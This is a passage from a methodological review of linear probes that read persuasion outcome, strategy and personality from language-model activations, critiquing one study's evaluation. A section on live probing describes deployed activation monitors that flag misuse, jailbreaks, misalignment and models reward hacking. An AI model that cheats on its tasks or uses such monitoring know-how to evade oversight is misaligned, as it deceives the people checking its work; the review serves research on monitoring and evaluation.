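Labels can also cover different amounts of text. Alfano and colleagues compared a classifier trained on one label per session with an identical one trained on one label per chunk (a single request, action or explanation). They scored both with a version of AUROC that counts only false-alarm rates up to 10%. The chunk-trained classifier was better at locating harmful requests (0.90 against 0.64), while the session-trained one was slightly better at recognising that a session contained harm (0.96 against 0.95). This is a reason to be cautious about using persuasion probes to locate the moment of persuasion, because they learn from only one outcome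 label per conversation.

### Four ways to train the outcome probe

Jaipersaud and colleagues compared four training designs. They trained the context probe, which they used for their main results, on entire conversations, and the no-context probe on individual turns. Most of the evidence about the outcome came in the final turn, and they worried that a probe might rely on that turn too heavily, so they trained the hold-1 probe on conversations without it. They presumably trained the hold-2 probe on conversations without the last two turns.

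They tested all four on DailyPersuasion. In the turn test, the probe receives one message from the persuadee on its own and classifies it as persuaded or not.

| Training design | Accuracy on single turns | Precision on single turns | Recall on single turns | Accuracy on full conversations | Accuracy without the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 91% | 91% | 91% | 95% | 95% |
| No-context | 68% | 60% | 97% | 97% | 89% |
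| Hold-1 | 83% | 86% | 75% | 96% | 95% |
| Hold-2 | 71% | 80% | 50% | 94% | 76% |

Precision is the share of "persuaded" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of persuaded turns that the probe finds.

The probe trained on single turns did worst when tested on them. It identified nearly all the persuaded turns, but also labelled more than half of the others as persuaded. The training labels may explain this. The paper doesn't say how individual turns were labelled, but if each turn inherited the outcome of its conversation, a sceptical question early in a successful conversation would have been labelled "persuaded". The context probe had an easier task, because the persuadee accepts or refuses at the end of the scripted training conversations. It may have learned mainly to recognise acceptance in the latest message, which would work well on single turns.

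The 91% applies only to clear cases, because GPT-4o labelled the turns and the test leaves out those it labelled "uncertain". In the published example, where Sam would rather play video games than volunteer at a food bank, GPT-4o labelled three of his six turns uncertain, including "Well, maybe you're right. But I still have concerns about the time commitment."

The accuracies on full conversations are less informative than they look, because the accompanying precision and recall imply that well over 90% of the test conversations ended in persuasion. A probe that always predicted "persuaded" would therefore be about as accurate as the context probe, which scored 95%.

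For the same reason, the context probe's unchanged 95% without the last turn isn't strong evidence that it didn't rely on that turn. Removing the last turn also doesn't always remove the decision. For example, Kyle agrees to try meditation in turn 10, and turn 11 is only Sophia's friendly reply. The hold-2 probe's fall from 94% to 76% shows that some probes can rely heavily on the last turn.

Jaipersaud and colleagues chose the context design because of these results, so they selected it on test data too. But there were only four candidates, and the chosen design had an eight-point lead on single turns, so luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for a choice between neighbouring layers.

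### Leakage between training and test conversations

Test examples can also resemble the training examples so closely that a probe can succeed by memorising, which is called leakage. Suppose a researcher has 100 conversations of 20 turns each, 50 of which were successful conversations, and labels every turn with its conversation's outcome. If the researcher shuffles the 2,000 turns and sets aside 400 for testing, the average conversation will have 16 turns in the training set and 4 in the test set.

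A probe can then do well by recognising conversations. Once it has learned that turns about Kyle's breakup are labelled "persuaded", it can label the remaining turns about the breakup correctly without detecting persuasion. It could even succeed if the outcomes were random, because 3,072 weights are enough to memorise 100 conversations.

Splitting by conversation, with 80 for training and 20 for testing, fixes this problem. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the probe's expected accuracy would now be 50%. However, the 400 test turns come from only 20 conversations, each with a single outcome, so they are not independent. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2 percentage points for 400 independent examples and 9 points for 20, and the real uncertainty is closer to 9.

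Conversations on the same topic may still appear in both the training and test sets. The synthetic training set would have about six conversations on each of its 16 topics. If most of the vacation conversations end in agreement, a probe can learn to predict success from the mention of vacations, and this will raise its score on the test conversations about vacations. The researcher can prevent this by training on the workplace, education and community topics and testing on the 25 or so family conversations.

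Even then, GPT-4o wrote every conversation, so the probe may have learned how that model phrases agreement, which could be more uniform than how people phrase it. To check, the researcher could have a second model write 50 of the conversations, then train the probe on one model's 50 and test it on the other's.

Jaipersaud and colleagues avoided most of these problems by testing on datasets that other researchers had built. No conversation appears in both the training and test sets, and the training set has no conversations about charity. But in every dataset except PersuasionForGood, a GPT model wrote the conversations.

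Larger projects take similar precautions. Alfano and colleagues kept related conversations in the same part of the split. They also treated each group of related conversations as a unit when estimating uncertainty, which reduced 6,282 test sessions to 3,619 groups. Kramár and colleagues took their harmless training prompts from one Google product and their harmless validation and test prompts from another.

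### The cost of probing and prompting

Jaipersaud and colleagues compared the speed of their probes with that of prompting, using only 5 synthetic examples for readings after every token, 10 for readings after every turn and 20 for readings of whole conversations. The probes were much faster, especially when readings were frequent or when prompting meant calling a commercial model over the internet. But the comparison assumes that the activations already exist.

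A strategy probe takes about 9,000 multiplications per reading, while the reader model takes about three billion per token. The total computation therefore depends almost entirely on how many tokens a model processes. The table gives the numbers for an invented conversation of 20 turns with 25 tokens each, with a reading after every turn and prompts that add 50 tokens per question.

| Method | Tokens processed for one question | Tokens processed for seven questions |
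|---|---|---|
| Probes, activations already computed | 0 | 0 |
| Probes, activations still to compute | 500 | 500 |
| Prompting, with the conversation kept in memory | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Prompting, rereading the conversation each time | 6,250 | 43,750 |

On an archive of transcripts, prompting a model with one question takes 3 to 12 times as much compute as probing it. With seven questions, it takes 15 to 88 times as much. The gap grows with the number of readings. If the model reread a 500-token conversation to answer one question after each token, it would process about 150,000 tokens, while the probe would still need only 500. These figures leave out the work of producing labelled training conversations, which zero-shot prompting doesn't need.

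The savings are much larger when the activations are already available. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier with similar accuracy. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes added virtually no computation and detected jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

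### Live probing in 2026

Jaipersaud and colleagues worked with saved transcripts. Since then, several AI companies have started probing deployed models. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyber misuse. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (January 2026), a research digest, both Google DeepMind and Anthropic use cascades, in which a probe that takes little compute checks everything and sends some cases to a language model. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, sending the language model the 8% of cases with the least certain probe scores gave a lower error than using either alone, although the error bars were wide.

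OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on its task. Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who worked on the persuasion study, co-wrote the Goodfire paper.

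Alfano and colleagues measured how much live probing slows a model when every token has to wait for its score. With 64 simultaneous users and a separate graphics processor for the probe, the model's output fell by 0.6%. When the probe shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Across all the loads they tested, sharing a processor reduced output by at most 8%.

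Smaller teams can use open software such as Khatri's Undercurrent library, which can stop a response when a probe flags it. His speed tests used GPT-2 on a laptop, so they are weak evidence of its speed on large models. He also describes an easy mistake to make with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Its Llama layers return the residual stream in two parts, and code that saves only the first captures the feed-forward output instead. A probe trained on the residual stream would then receive the wrong input without any error message.

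These monitors look for hacking, cheating and other misbehaviour rather than persuasion, and many are no longer linear. Alfano and colleagues use a small recurrent network, which carries information from one token to the next. It has about 350,000 parameters and was trained on over a million labelled chunks. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the linear probe that averaged over tokens had a weighted error of 6.2%, compared with 2.6% for the more complex design they selected. For monitoring, the extra accuracy matters more than whether the answer was already in the activations or the probe computed it.

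## Strategy probes compared with a reference model

Jaipersaud and colleagues write that probes "even outperform prompting in some settings", and their example is identifying the persuader's strategy. For each turn, they averaged the probe's probabilities over many conversations from PersuasionForGood, the human charity dataset, and measured how close this average was to the same average from GPT-4.1-Nano, their reference model. They did not measure how often the probe chose the right strategy, and a probe can do very well on their measure while labelling individual conversations wrongly.

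### The case for a reference model

Jaipersaud and colleagues compared the strategy probe with a reference model instead of counting the turns on which the probe and a human coder chose the same appeal. They considered the human labels too noisy, given the kappa of 0.33 between GPT and a human annotator. This concern is reasonable, since a low score against such labels may not reflect a fault in the probe. A reference model can also label any number of conversations.

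They compare their method to reference-based evaluation, in which researchers score a system's output by its similarity to a reference text. However, one of the two papers they cite for this practice, *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), warns against it. Liu, Lowe and colleagues found that scores comparing a chatbot's reply with a single reference reply correlated very weakly with human judgements of Twitter conversations, and not at all with those of technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system.

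Even noisy human labels could have shown whether the probe or the prompted model matched human judgments more closely. Random labeling errors would have narrowed the gap between their scores but would not, on average, have changed which one scored higher.

The argument for a reference model is stronger when the aim is to save money or time. An analyst who already trusts GPT to sort thousands of conversations may want a faster way to get the same labels, even where people would disagree with them. But the probe would still have to match GPT's labels conversation by conversation.

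### The Jensen-Shannon distance

After turn 5, say, each method has read the first five turns of every conversation and assigned each one three probabilities, for logical, emotional and credibility appeal. Jaipersaud and colleagues average these over all the conversations, which gives one mix of strategies per method for turn 5. They then compute the Jensen-Shannon distance between two such mixes. If $P$ is the probe's mix, $Q$ is the reference model's, and $M$ is the midpoint $(P+Q)/2$, the distance is

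$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,M) + D(Q\,\|\,M)}{2}}, \qquad D(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they become more different. *Diverging Divergences* (Lu, Henchion and Mac Namee, 2020) describes two drawbacks of using it on its own. Its value depends on which mix comes first, and it can become infinite if one mix gives a label a probability of zero. Comparing both mixes with their midpoint solves both problems. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no label in common.

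The following invented averages show the calculation for one turn.

| | Logical | Emotional | Credibility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, $P$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Reference, $Q$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Midpoint, $M$ | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1 |
| $P \log_2 (P/M)$ | −0.058 | 0.166 | −0.069 | 0.039 |
| $Q \log_2 (Q/M)$ | 0.083 | −0.117 | 0.075 | 0.041 |

The two sums average 0.040, and the square root of that is 0.20. If prompting Llama gave an average of 0.50 logical, 0.20 emotional and 0.30 credibility, its distance from the reference would be 0.29, so the probe would be closer to the reference for this turn.

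Jaipersaud and colleagues don't give the logarithm base when they describe the measure. Lu and colleagues, whom they cite for it, use base 2, but the function in the Python library SciPy uses natural logarithms by default. If the 0.20 is in base 2, it would be 0.17 with natural logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every distance by the same factor, so it can't affect which method is closer.

Lu and colleagues use the underlying divergence to find the words that best distinguish two collections of text, such as sports and education articles from the *New York Times*. Overall word frequencies are what matter for that task, but evaluating a classifier also requires checking whether each item has the right label.

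### Results on the charity conversations

On most turns, the probe's average probability was closer to GPT-4.1-Nano's than the one obtained by prompting the reader model, Llama-3.2-3B. Both the probe and GPT-4.1-Nano gave credibility the highest average probability on most turns. Jaipersaud and colleagues point out that this matches the original annotations by Wang and colleagues. In those annotations, 58% of the sentences given one of the three classical labels were credibility appeals, 24% were logical and 18% were emotional.

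The match is looser at the start of conversations. GPT-4.1-Nano mostly labelled turns 1 to 3 as emotional appeal, and Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that it was labelling greetings as emotional. The human coders, who gave greetings no strategy label, found that credibility appeals were more common near the beginning than later. The probe has no "no strategy" option, so an even split of probability among the three appeals would be a sensible output for a greeting, but it would score worse on this measure than an output of "emotional".

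All three methods also favoured emotional appeal after turn 23, when only a few long conversations were left. These conversations may really have ended in emotional pleas, or the models may have classified thanks and goodbyes the same way GPT-4.1-Nano seems to have classified greetings.

The probe's average also rose and fell as the two speakers took turns. The persuader speaks on odd turns and the persuadee on even ones, and the swings largely disappeared when the researchers plotted only odd or only even turns. On odd turns, the probe's curve was almost identical to GPT-4.1-Nano's. This favours the probe, because the persuader's turns are the ones that contain strategies. The swings also suggest that the probe responds strongly to the latest message, whoever wrote it. A comparison restricted to the persuader's turns would be fairer, and it might well show a larger advantage for the probe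 over prompting.

The averages for the probe and prompting come from 200 conversations, and the reference average comes from 140. Jaipersaud and colleagues don't say whether the 140 are among the 200. If they are different conversations, some of the distance is due to chance. Even if two methods gave every conversation the same single, firm label, and both samples were drawn from the same underlying mix, their averages over 200 and 140 conversations would be about 0.06 apart. The error bands in the plots show 0.3 standard deviations, which is not a standard confidence interval, and the researchers report no test of whether the probe's lead on any turn exceeds chance.

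### One conversation in detail

Jaipersaud and colleagues also plot the strategy probe's readings for one conversation they describe as dominated by credibility appeals. They report that the probability of credibility peaks at turns 11, 17 and 19, and that these peaks correspond to explicit credibility appeals. They see no clear credibility appeals before turn 10, although the probability is already moderately high in those turns.

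The transcript only partly supports this description. The table lists all the persuader's turns, with the labels that seem to fit best under Wang and colleagues' definitions.

| Turn | The persuader's message | Likely label | Reported peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A greeting | None | |
| 3 | Has the persuadee donated through online tasks before? | Personal-related inquiry | |
| 5 | I usually donate part of my bonus. Have you heard of Save the Children? | Personal story, source-related inquiry | |
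| 7 | The charity works in almost 120 countries | Credibility appeal | |
| 9 | Its partners include IKEA and Walt Disney Studios, and here is a page about its leadership | Credibility appeal | |
| 11 | Anyone can join, and someone I talked to who worked there has been to Africa | Credibility appeal or personal story | Yes |
| 13 | Even one cent helps | Foot-in-the-door | |
| 15 | Here is the link for donating | Donation information | |
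| 17 | Donations are anonymous and can be any amount | Donation information | Yes |
| 19 | The charity has clear financial reports and reputable partners | Credibility appeal | Yes |
| 21 | Thanks and goodbye | None | |

The peak at turn 19 is clearly right, and the one at turn 11 is defensible. Turn 17 gives practical information about how to donate, which fits none of the probe's three labels, though the famous partners mentioned earlier may have influenced the probe's output there.

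Wang and colleagues define a credibility appeal as using credentials or an organisation's impact to earn trust. The list of well-known partners in turns 7 and 9, with a link to the trustees, surely qualifies, so the moderately high probability on those turns looks correct, though it could have been higher. The persuader makes no credibility appeal in turns 1 to 5, so a high probability there would be a mistake or a side effect of the missing "none" label.

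Other readers may label some of these turns differently, which supports the researchers' point about subjectivity but also makes the example weak evidence. The researchers chose their examples at random, which guards against picking a flattering conversation, but a reader could still find an appeal in a message because the curve peaks there. To avoid that, someone would have to label the turns before seeing the probe's output.

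### Why a perfect average can hide wrong labels

The comparison over 200 conversations has a more basic problem, which an example with two conversations can show. Suppose that at turn 11 the persuader in conversation A cites the charity's rating, while the persuader in B describes children in a war zone. GPT-4.1-Nano labels A as credibility and B as emotional. The probe swaps the two labels. Prompting Llama gives both the right label, but with less confidence. Each cell lists the probabilities of logical, emotional and credibility appeal, in that order.

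| | Conversation A | Conversation B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1, 0.1, **0.8** | 0.1, **0.8**, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Probe | 0.1, **0.8**, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, **0.8** | 0.1, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Prompting | 0.3, 0.1, **0.6** | 0.3, **0.6**, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.35, 0.35 |

The probe's average equals the reference's, so its distance is 0, the best possible score. Prompting's distance is 0.22. The probe therefore scores better on this measure, even though it labelled both conversations wrongly and prompting labelled both correctly.

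The problem is that averaging the probabilities before measuring the distance lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If the researchers had measured the distance for each conversation and then averaged, the probe's average distance would have been 0.67 and prompting's 0.22, so prompting would have done better.

Statisticians have studied this effect in quantification, the task of estimating how common each class is in a collection. Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, explains that a classifier's error on individual items grows with the sum of its false positives and false negatives, while its error in estimating how common a class is grows with the difference between them. For example, a classifier with 30 false positives and 30 false negatives makes 60 mistakes but still gets the total number of items in the class exactly right.

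A probe is unlikely to swap every label, but errors partly cancel out often enough to be a concern. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), for example, reports that models prompted to classify single utterances had trouble telling the labels "why" and "question" apart. Removing either label raised the average F1 score from about 0.6 to more than 0.7, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models confused the two in both directions. If the models made both errors equally often, the total for each label would have been correct, and a comparison of averages would have missed the classifier's main weakness.

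A classifier that ignored the text and returned the reference's average mix for every conversation would also have a distance of 0, which is one reason to compare probes with simple baselines.

The measure does give reliable evidence of disagreement. If two methods read the same conversations and their average probabilities differ, they must disagree on at least some of those conversations. The squared distance between the averages is never larger than the average of the squared distances for the individual conversations. A large distance for prompting would therefore show that Llama's answers differ from GPT-4.1-Nano's, but a small distance for the probe doesn't show that its readings agree with GPT-4.1-Nano's.

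### What "outperform prompting" means here

On most turns of the charity conversations, the probe's average mix of appeals was closer to GPT-4.1-Nano's average than the mix from prompting Llama-3.2-3B was. This doesn't establish that the probe labelled more turns correctly than prompting did, whether judged against human labels or GPT's.

"Prompting" here also means prompting one small Llama model without any examples. The probe was trained on about 300 labelled conversations written by a GPT model, while the prompted Llama had to apply the three terms without such training. A few labelled examples in the prompt might have narrowed the gap. The study can't show whether the probe also beats prompting GPT-4.1-Nano, because GPT-4.1-Nano is the reference model and its distance from itself is always zero.

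Llama's activations may contain information about strategy that the model doesn't output when prompted. If so, probes would be useful even where computing power is plentiful. But the probe would have to classify some turns correctly that the prompted model gets wrong, and the averages don't show whether it does.

The averages are better evidence for claims about the whole dataset. Jaipersaud and colleagues present this comparison as a study of patterns across conversations, and the claim that credibility appeals are the most common kind on most turns is about averages. The probe, GPT-4.1-Nano and the human annotations agree, which makes that claim fairly convincing for PersuasionForGood.

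Even if a probe's average is correct on one dataset, it may be wrong on another. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) shows that an imperfect classifier can count a class perfectly, but only under specific conditions. Suppose a probe recognises 80% of credibility appeals and mistakes 20% of other appeals for them. If half of all appeals are credibility appeals, the probe counts 40% + 10% = 50%, which is correct. If only 20% are, it counts 16% + 16% = 32%. An analyst who tested the probe on charity conversations and then applied it to political ones could badly overestimate how often speakers appeal to credibility if such appeals are rarer there.

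Wrong labels also matter when researchers relate strategy to something else about the same conversation, as Jaipersaud and colleagues do when they correlate the strategy probe's output with the persuadee's personality. Swapping labels between conversations would leave the average mix of strategies unchanged but could weaken or reverse the correlation.

### Measures for individual turns

A direct test would compare the probe's label with a human label for each item. PersuasionForGood has the necessary human labels. In 2019, Wang and colleagues, who created the dataset, used them to train and test a neural network that sorted sentences into the ten strategies and a "non-strategy" class. It chose the same label as the human coders for 74.8% of sentences, and its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, was 59.6%. Always choosing the most common label, "non-strategy", would have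 given 40% accuracy. Wang and colleagues give this baseline as 18.1%, but that is the share of credibility appeals. The network did much better than 40%, so the human labels are consistent enough for a classifier to learn.

Because the human labels apply to sentences rather than turns, researchers would have to take the activation at the end of each sentence. With the 1,341 sentences that have a classical label, they could then report several results for the probe, the prompted Llama and GPT-4.1-Nano:

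- **Accuracy**, which needs to be well above 58% to mean much, because a classifier that always answers "credibility" reaches that level.
- **Macro F1**, which gives each appeal equal weight. The classifier that always answers "credibility" would score only about 0.24.
- **A confusion matrix**, a table of how often the method gives each label to sentences of each true type. It would expose swapped labels immediately.
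- **The average distance per sentence** between the probe's probabilities and the reference model's, if the aim is to replace GPT rather than to match people.

The uncertainty of each result should be estimated by resampling whole conversations rather than single sentences. Jaipersaud and colleagues showed that this kind of test is feasible when they checked the outcome probe's readings of individual persuadee messages against human labels such as "agree to donate".

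If the human labels still seemed too noisy, the researchers could test whether GPT-4.1-Nano's labels are good enough to replace them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical test for this that needs only a modest number of human-labeled examples. A later version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels for each item and replaces one of them with the model's. The model passes if agreement within the mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human ones. About 100 items are often enough. In experiments on real data, models passed in only about half of the cases, and the result depended mainly on the task. The main PersuasionForGood annotations wouldn't be enough for such a test, because the coders divided most of the conversations among themselves, but several people could label about 100 of the persuader's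 turns without much work.

Several studies from 2026 report results for individual turns or sentences, but they tested prompted models rather than probes. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* reports a macro F1 of 0.60 to 0.62 for single utterances. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* reports moderate performance for models tested sentence by sentence on six broad strategies.

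In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), the model's score depended heavily on the measure. The study let the model name up to three techniques per turn and counted a technique as present if either of two expert annotators had marked it. The best setup had an accuracy of 98.1% by this lenient standard but a precision of 58.3%, which suggests that neither expert had marked about four in ten of the techniques it named.

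*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three appeals as the strategy probe but avoids the forced choice. GPT-5.1 scored each of the persuader's messages from 0 to 2 for logic, emotion and credibility separately, so a greeting can score zero on all three. Among 32 people who reported their beliefs before and after talking to GPT-5, credibility appeals were associated with slightly less persuasion, and the same was true in 750 debates from an earlier study. These results depend on GPT-5.1 giving high scores to the right conversations, as well as getting the overall mix of appeals right.

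*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) also uses linear probes, but they distinguish the correct answer to a question from the answer that a persuasive prompt promotes, and don't identify strategies. There still seems to be no published turn-by-turn test of a strategy probe against human labels.

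## Personality probes compared with questionnaires

Personality has an outside benchmark, unlike strategy labels, which depend on how someone reads a message. The persuadees in PersuasionForGood answered a questionnaire about themselves before they chatted. Jaipersaud and colleagues compared those answers with predictions from their probes, a prompted Llama-3.2-3B, and a prompted GPT-4.1-Nano in 100 conversations. The probes did best on extraversion and worse on conscientiousness and agreeableness, and no method was best overall.

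### The Big Five and the 1-to-5 scale

The Big Five traits come from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which descriptions of people tend to go together. For example, people who start conversations also tend to feel comfortable around strangers, so both count towards extraversion. A questionnaire asks how far someone agrees with such statements, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, and reverses the score for statements that describe the low end of a trait. The statements below come from the IPIP-50, a public 50-item questionnaire. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had a language model answer it on behalf of fictional characters.

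| Trait | A high scorer agrees that | A low scorer agrees that |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | I have a vivid imagination | I am not interested in abstract ideas |
| Conscientiousness | I follow a schedule | I shirk my duties |
| Extraversion | I start conversations | I keep in the background |
| Agreeableness | I sympathize with others' feelings | I insult people |
| Neuroticism | I get stressed out easily | I am relaxed most of the time |

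Many people score near the middle. For example, one PersuasionForGood persuadee, who donated $2, scored 3.6 for agreeableness, 3.2 for conscientiousness and exactly 3 for the other three traits (Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024, *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome*).

The probes have no middle. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained each of the five on conversations labelled high or low, so its output $p$ is the probability of "high". To compare this with a questionnaire, they stretched it onto the same scale,

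$$\text{score} = 1 + 4p,$$

and computed the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the two scores.

This treats the probe's confidence as if it were the strength of the trait. Suppose a probe assigns a 95% probability to the persuadee above being high in agreeableness. The probe is arguably right, since the persuadee's 3.6 is above the midpoint, but the probe's score is 4.8, which gives a squared error of 1.44. A probe that learned nothing and always returned 0.5 would give a score of 3 and a squared error of 0.36. The measure can therefore assign a larger error to a confident, correct probe than to one that learned nothing.

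### The error of each method

On extraversion, the probes did slightly better than GPT-4.1-Nano, and prompting Llama did worst throughout. On conscientiousness, however, prompting Llama consistently had the lowest error. The three methods performed more similarly on agreeableness and neuroticism. Only GPT-4.1-Nano's error fell more or less steadily as the conversation went on, as one would expect from a method that gathers evidence about a fixed trait.

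The error bands in these plots show 0.1 standard deviations. With 100 conversations, that happens to equal one standard error, so the bands are more informative than those in the strategy plots. Jaipersaud and colleagues also tried to predict the persuaders' personalities, but they had only 20 conversations for the probe, so the same bands cover less than half a standard error on each side.

They attribute the mixed results to the difficulty of judging personality from a short chat, which is surely part of the answer. They also suggest that agreeableness may be "a more salient feature in the text" than extraversion, because all the methods had a lower error on it. We can't conclude this from the errors without knowing how much people differ on each trait.

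### The constant-guess baseline

Imagine a method that ignores the conversation and gives everyone the same score $c$. If the questionnaire scores have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its mean squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2.$$

The best constant prediction is the mean, and its mean squared error equals the variance of the trait. If most people have similar agreeableness scores, guessing the mean works well, and any method that stays near the mean will appear to predict agreeableness well. The following numbers are invented.

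| | Agreeableness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a constant guess at the mean | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Error of the model | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Share of the variance explained | −11% | 20% |

The model has learned something about extraversion but not about agreeableness. Although its error is lower on agreeableness, that error would have been lower still if the model had ignored the text.

The plots that Jaipersaud and colleagues published have no such baseline. The original PersuasionForGood paper, by Wang and colleagues, plots the distribution of each trait but gives no means or variances. Results from Zeng and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the average variance. They trained a model to predict the questionnaire scores from the same conversations, and reported its mean squared error (MSE) and $R^2$, the share of the variance explained. Since $R^2 = 1 - \text{MSE}/\sigma^2$, the variance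 is $\text{MSE}/(1 - R^2)$. One version of their model had an MSE of 0.441 and an $R^2$ of 0.387, and another had 0.488 and 0.319. Both pairs give a variance of about 0.72.

So a method needs an average error below roughly 0.72 across the five traits to show any ability to read personality from these conversations. The figure doesn't show which traits vary more than others, so it can't be used to answer the question about agreeableness. But the questionnaire data are public, and anyone could compute the five variances and add them to the plots.

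This problem also arises with real interviews, where the trait that looks most readable depends on whether scores are judged by error or by correlation. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) prompted three language models to score people on the Big Five. The lowest error was on openness, where GPT-4.1 Mini was off by an average of 0.54 points. But conscientiousness was the only trait on which any model's scores had a correlation above 0.15 with the questionnaire, and the errors on that trait were mostly above one point.

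Correlation also has a limitation, because it does not change when a method scores everyone a point too high. This is an advantage when evaluating a probe whose scores come from an arbitrary rescaling. A fair report would give both correlation and error, along with the error from guessing the same score for everyone.

### How much personality a conversation contains

A probe can detect personality only to the extent that the text contains information about it. Zhu and colleagues collected 555 interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences, and 518 of the participants had complete questionnaire scores. For whole traits, the highest correlation between a model's scores and the questionnaire scores was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason through the evidence before it answers, didn't make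 the scores more accurate. Repeated runs of GPT-4o Mini agreed very closely, so random variation in the answers doesn't explain the low correlations. The questionnaire had only two items per trait, so its scores are noisy, which probably lowers the correlations somewhat.

With excerpts of about 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06, and the one for extraversion was negative. With 1,000 words, the correlations for agreeableness and conscientiousness rose to about 0.2. The short excerpts gave the lowest errors for extraversion and openness despite containing the least information, which is another reason not to rely on error alone.

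A persuadee in PersuasionForGood writes around 160 words in total, which is much closer to the short excerpts than to the long ones. Many of those words are greetings and questions about the charity. Jaipersaud and colleagues cite a persuadee who asks how to donate, promises five dollars and says "i am alway happy to help". They note that it would be hard to tell from this whether the person is an introvert.

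More revealing conversations give better results. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people each hold 20 short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They designed each opening question to bring out one trait, for example by asking whether the participant would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A second model then scored the transcripts. The correlations with the IPIP-50 ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few participants, a 95% confidence interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.3 to almost 0.8, so the ranking of the traits is uncertain. But the contrast with the interviews makes sense, because a question about calling a friend is close to a questionnaire item, and potential donors aren't asked questions like that.

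Zeng and colleagues' $R^2$ of 0.387 doesn't fit this pattern. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, from charity chats that contain little personal information. Their predictions also improved as they gave the model less text at a time, and they settled on a single exchange between persuader and persuadee. Leakage between the training and test data would explain both results, because shorter pieces give a model more chances to match test text to a conversation in the training data. Zeng and colleagues mention five-fold cross-validation but don't say whether they kept each conversation in one fold. *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion* (2025) describes a similar model, also trained on the PersuasionForGood questionnaires, which feeds its estimates to a system that tailors appeals to the user. Any leakage would make such tailoring look more promising than it is.

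If the best possible predictions from the charity chats had a true correlation of 0.25 with questionnaire scores, even an ideal method would lower the error only from 0.72 to about 0.675. With 100 conversations and roughly bell-shaped scores, the standard error of that improvement would be about 0.035. A test of this size could easily miss the improvement, and small differences between probing and prompting would be just as hard to establish.

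### Tone and temperament

The turn-by-turn readings suggest that the probes respond to the current mood of a conversation. Jaipersaud and colleagues plot agreeableness and neuroticism for two conversations, one ending in a donation and one in a refusal. In the refusal, the probe readings were low for agreeableness and high for neuroticism most of the way through. The researchers say this reflects the argumentative tone between the two speakers.

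Most of the hostility, however, comes from the persuader. When the persuadee explains that "things are so tight at home", the persuader replies, "seriously? You can't even donate 0–2 dollars for other kids?" The persuadee stays fairly civil and asks sensible questions about where the money goes, and being unable to afford a donation doesn't make a person anxious or unkind. Neuroticism is highest at turns 2 to 5, but the persuader wrote two of those turns, and the persuadee's two are "I'm good. How is your day going?" and "I don't think I am currently able to give anything."

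In the successful conversation, agreeableness drops sharply at turn 6, when the persuadee asks for more information about the charity. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that the probe may register such questions as resistance. Neuroticism falls to 1.0, the lowest possible score, at turn 9. They link this drop to the persuadee's agreement to donate, but in the printed transcript the persuader asks for the donation at turn 9 and the persuadee pledges at turn 10.

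An estimate of a stable trait can move as evidence comes in, but it should settle, and one remark shouldn't make it completely certain. Swings like these look more like measurements of cooperation and conflict. The researchers also used low agreeableness to flag refusals, and one false alarm was a persuadee who had raised a pledge from $5 to $10 before complaining about being poor and about how much charity executives earn.

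Tone and trait do overlap. In the questionnaire data, more agreeable people were more likely to donate, one of the strongest links Wang and colleagues found. A probe that detected only willingness to donate would therefore have some success at predicting agreeableness. Researchers could check whether the probe detects anything more by testing it separately among people who donated and people who refused.

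### Extraversion and emotional appeals

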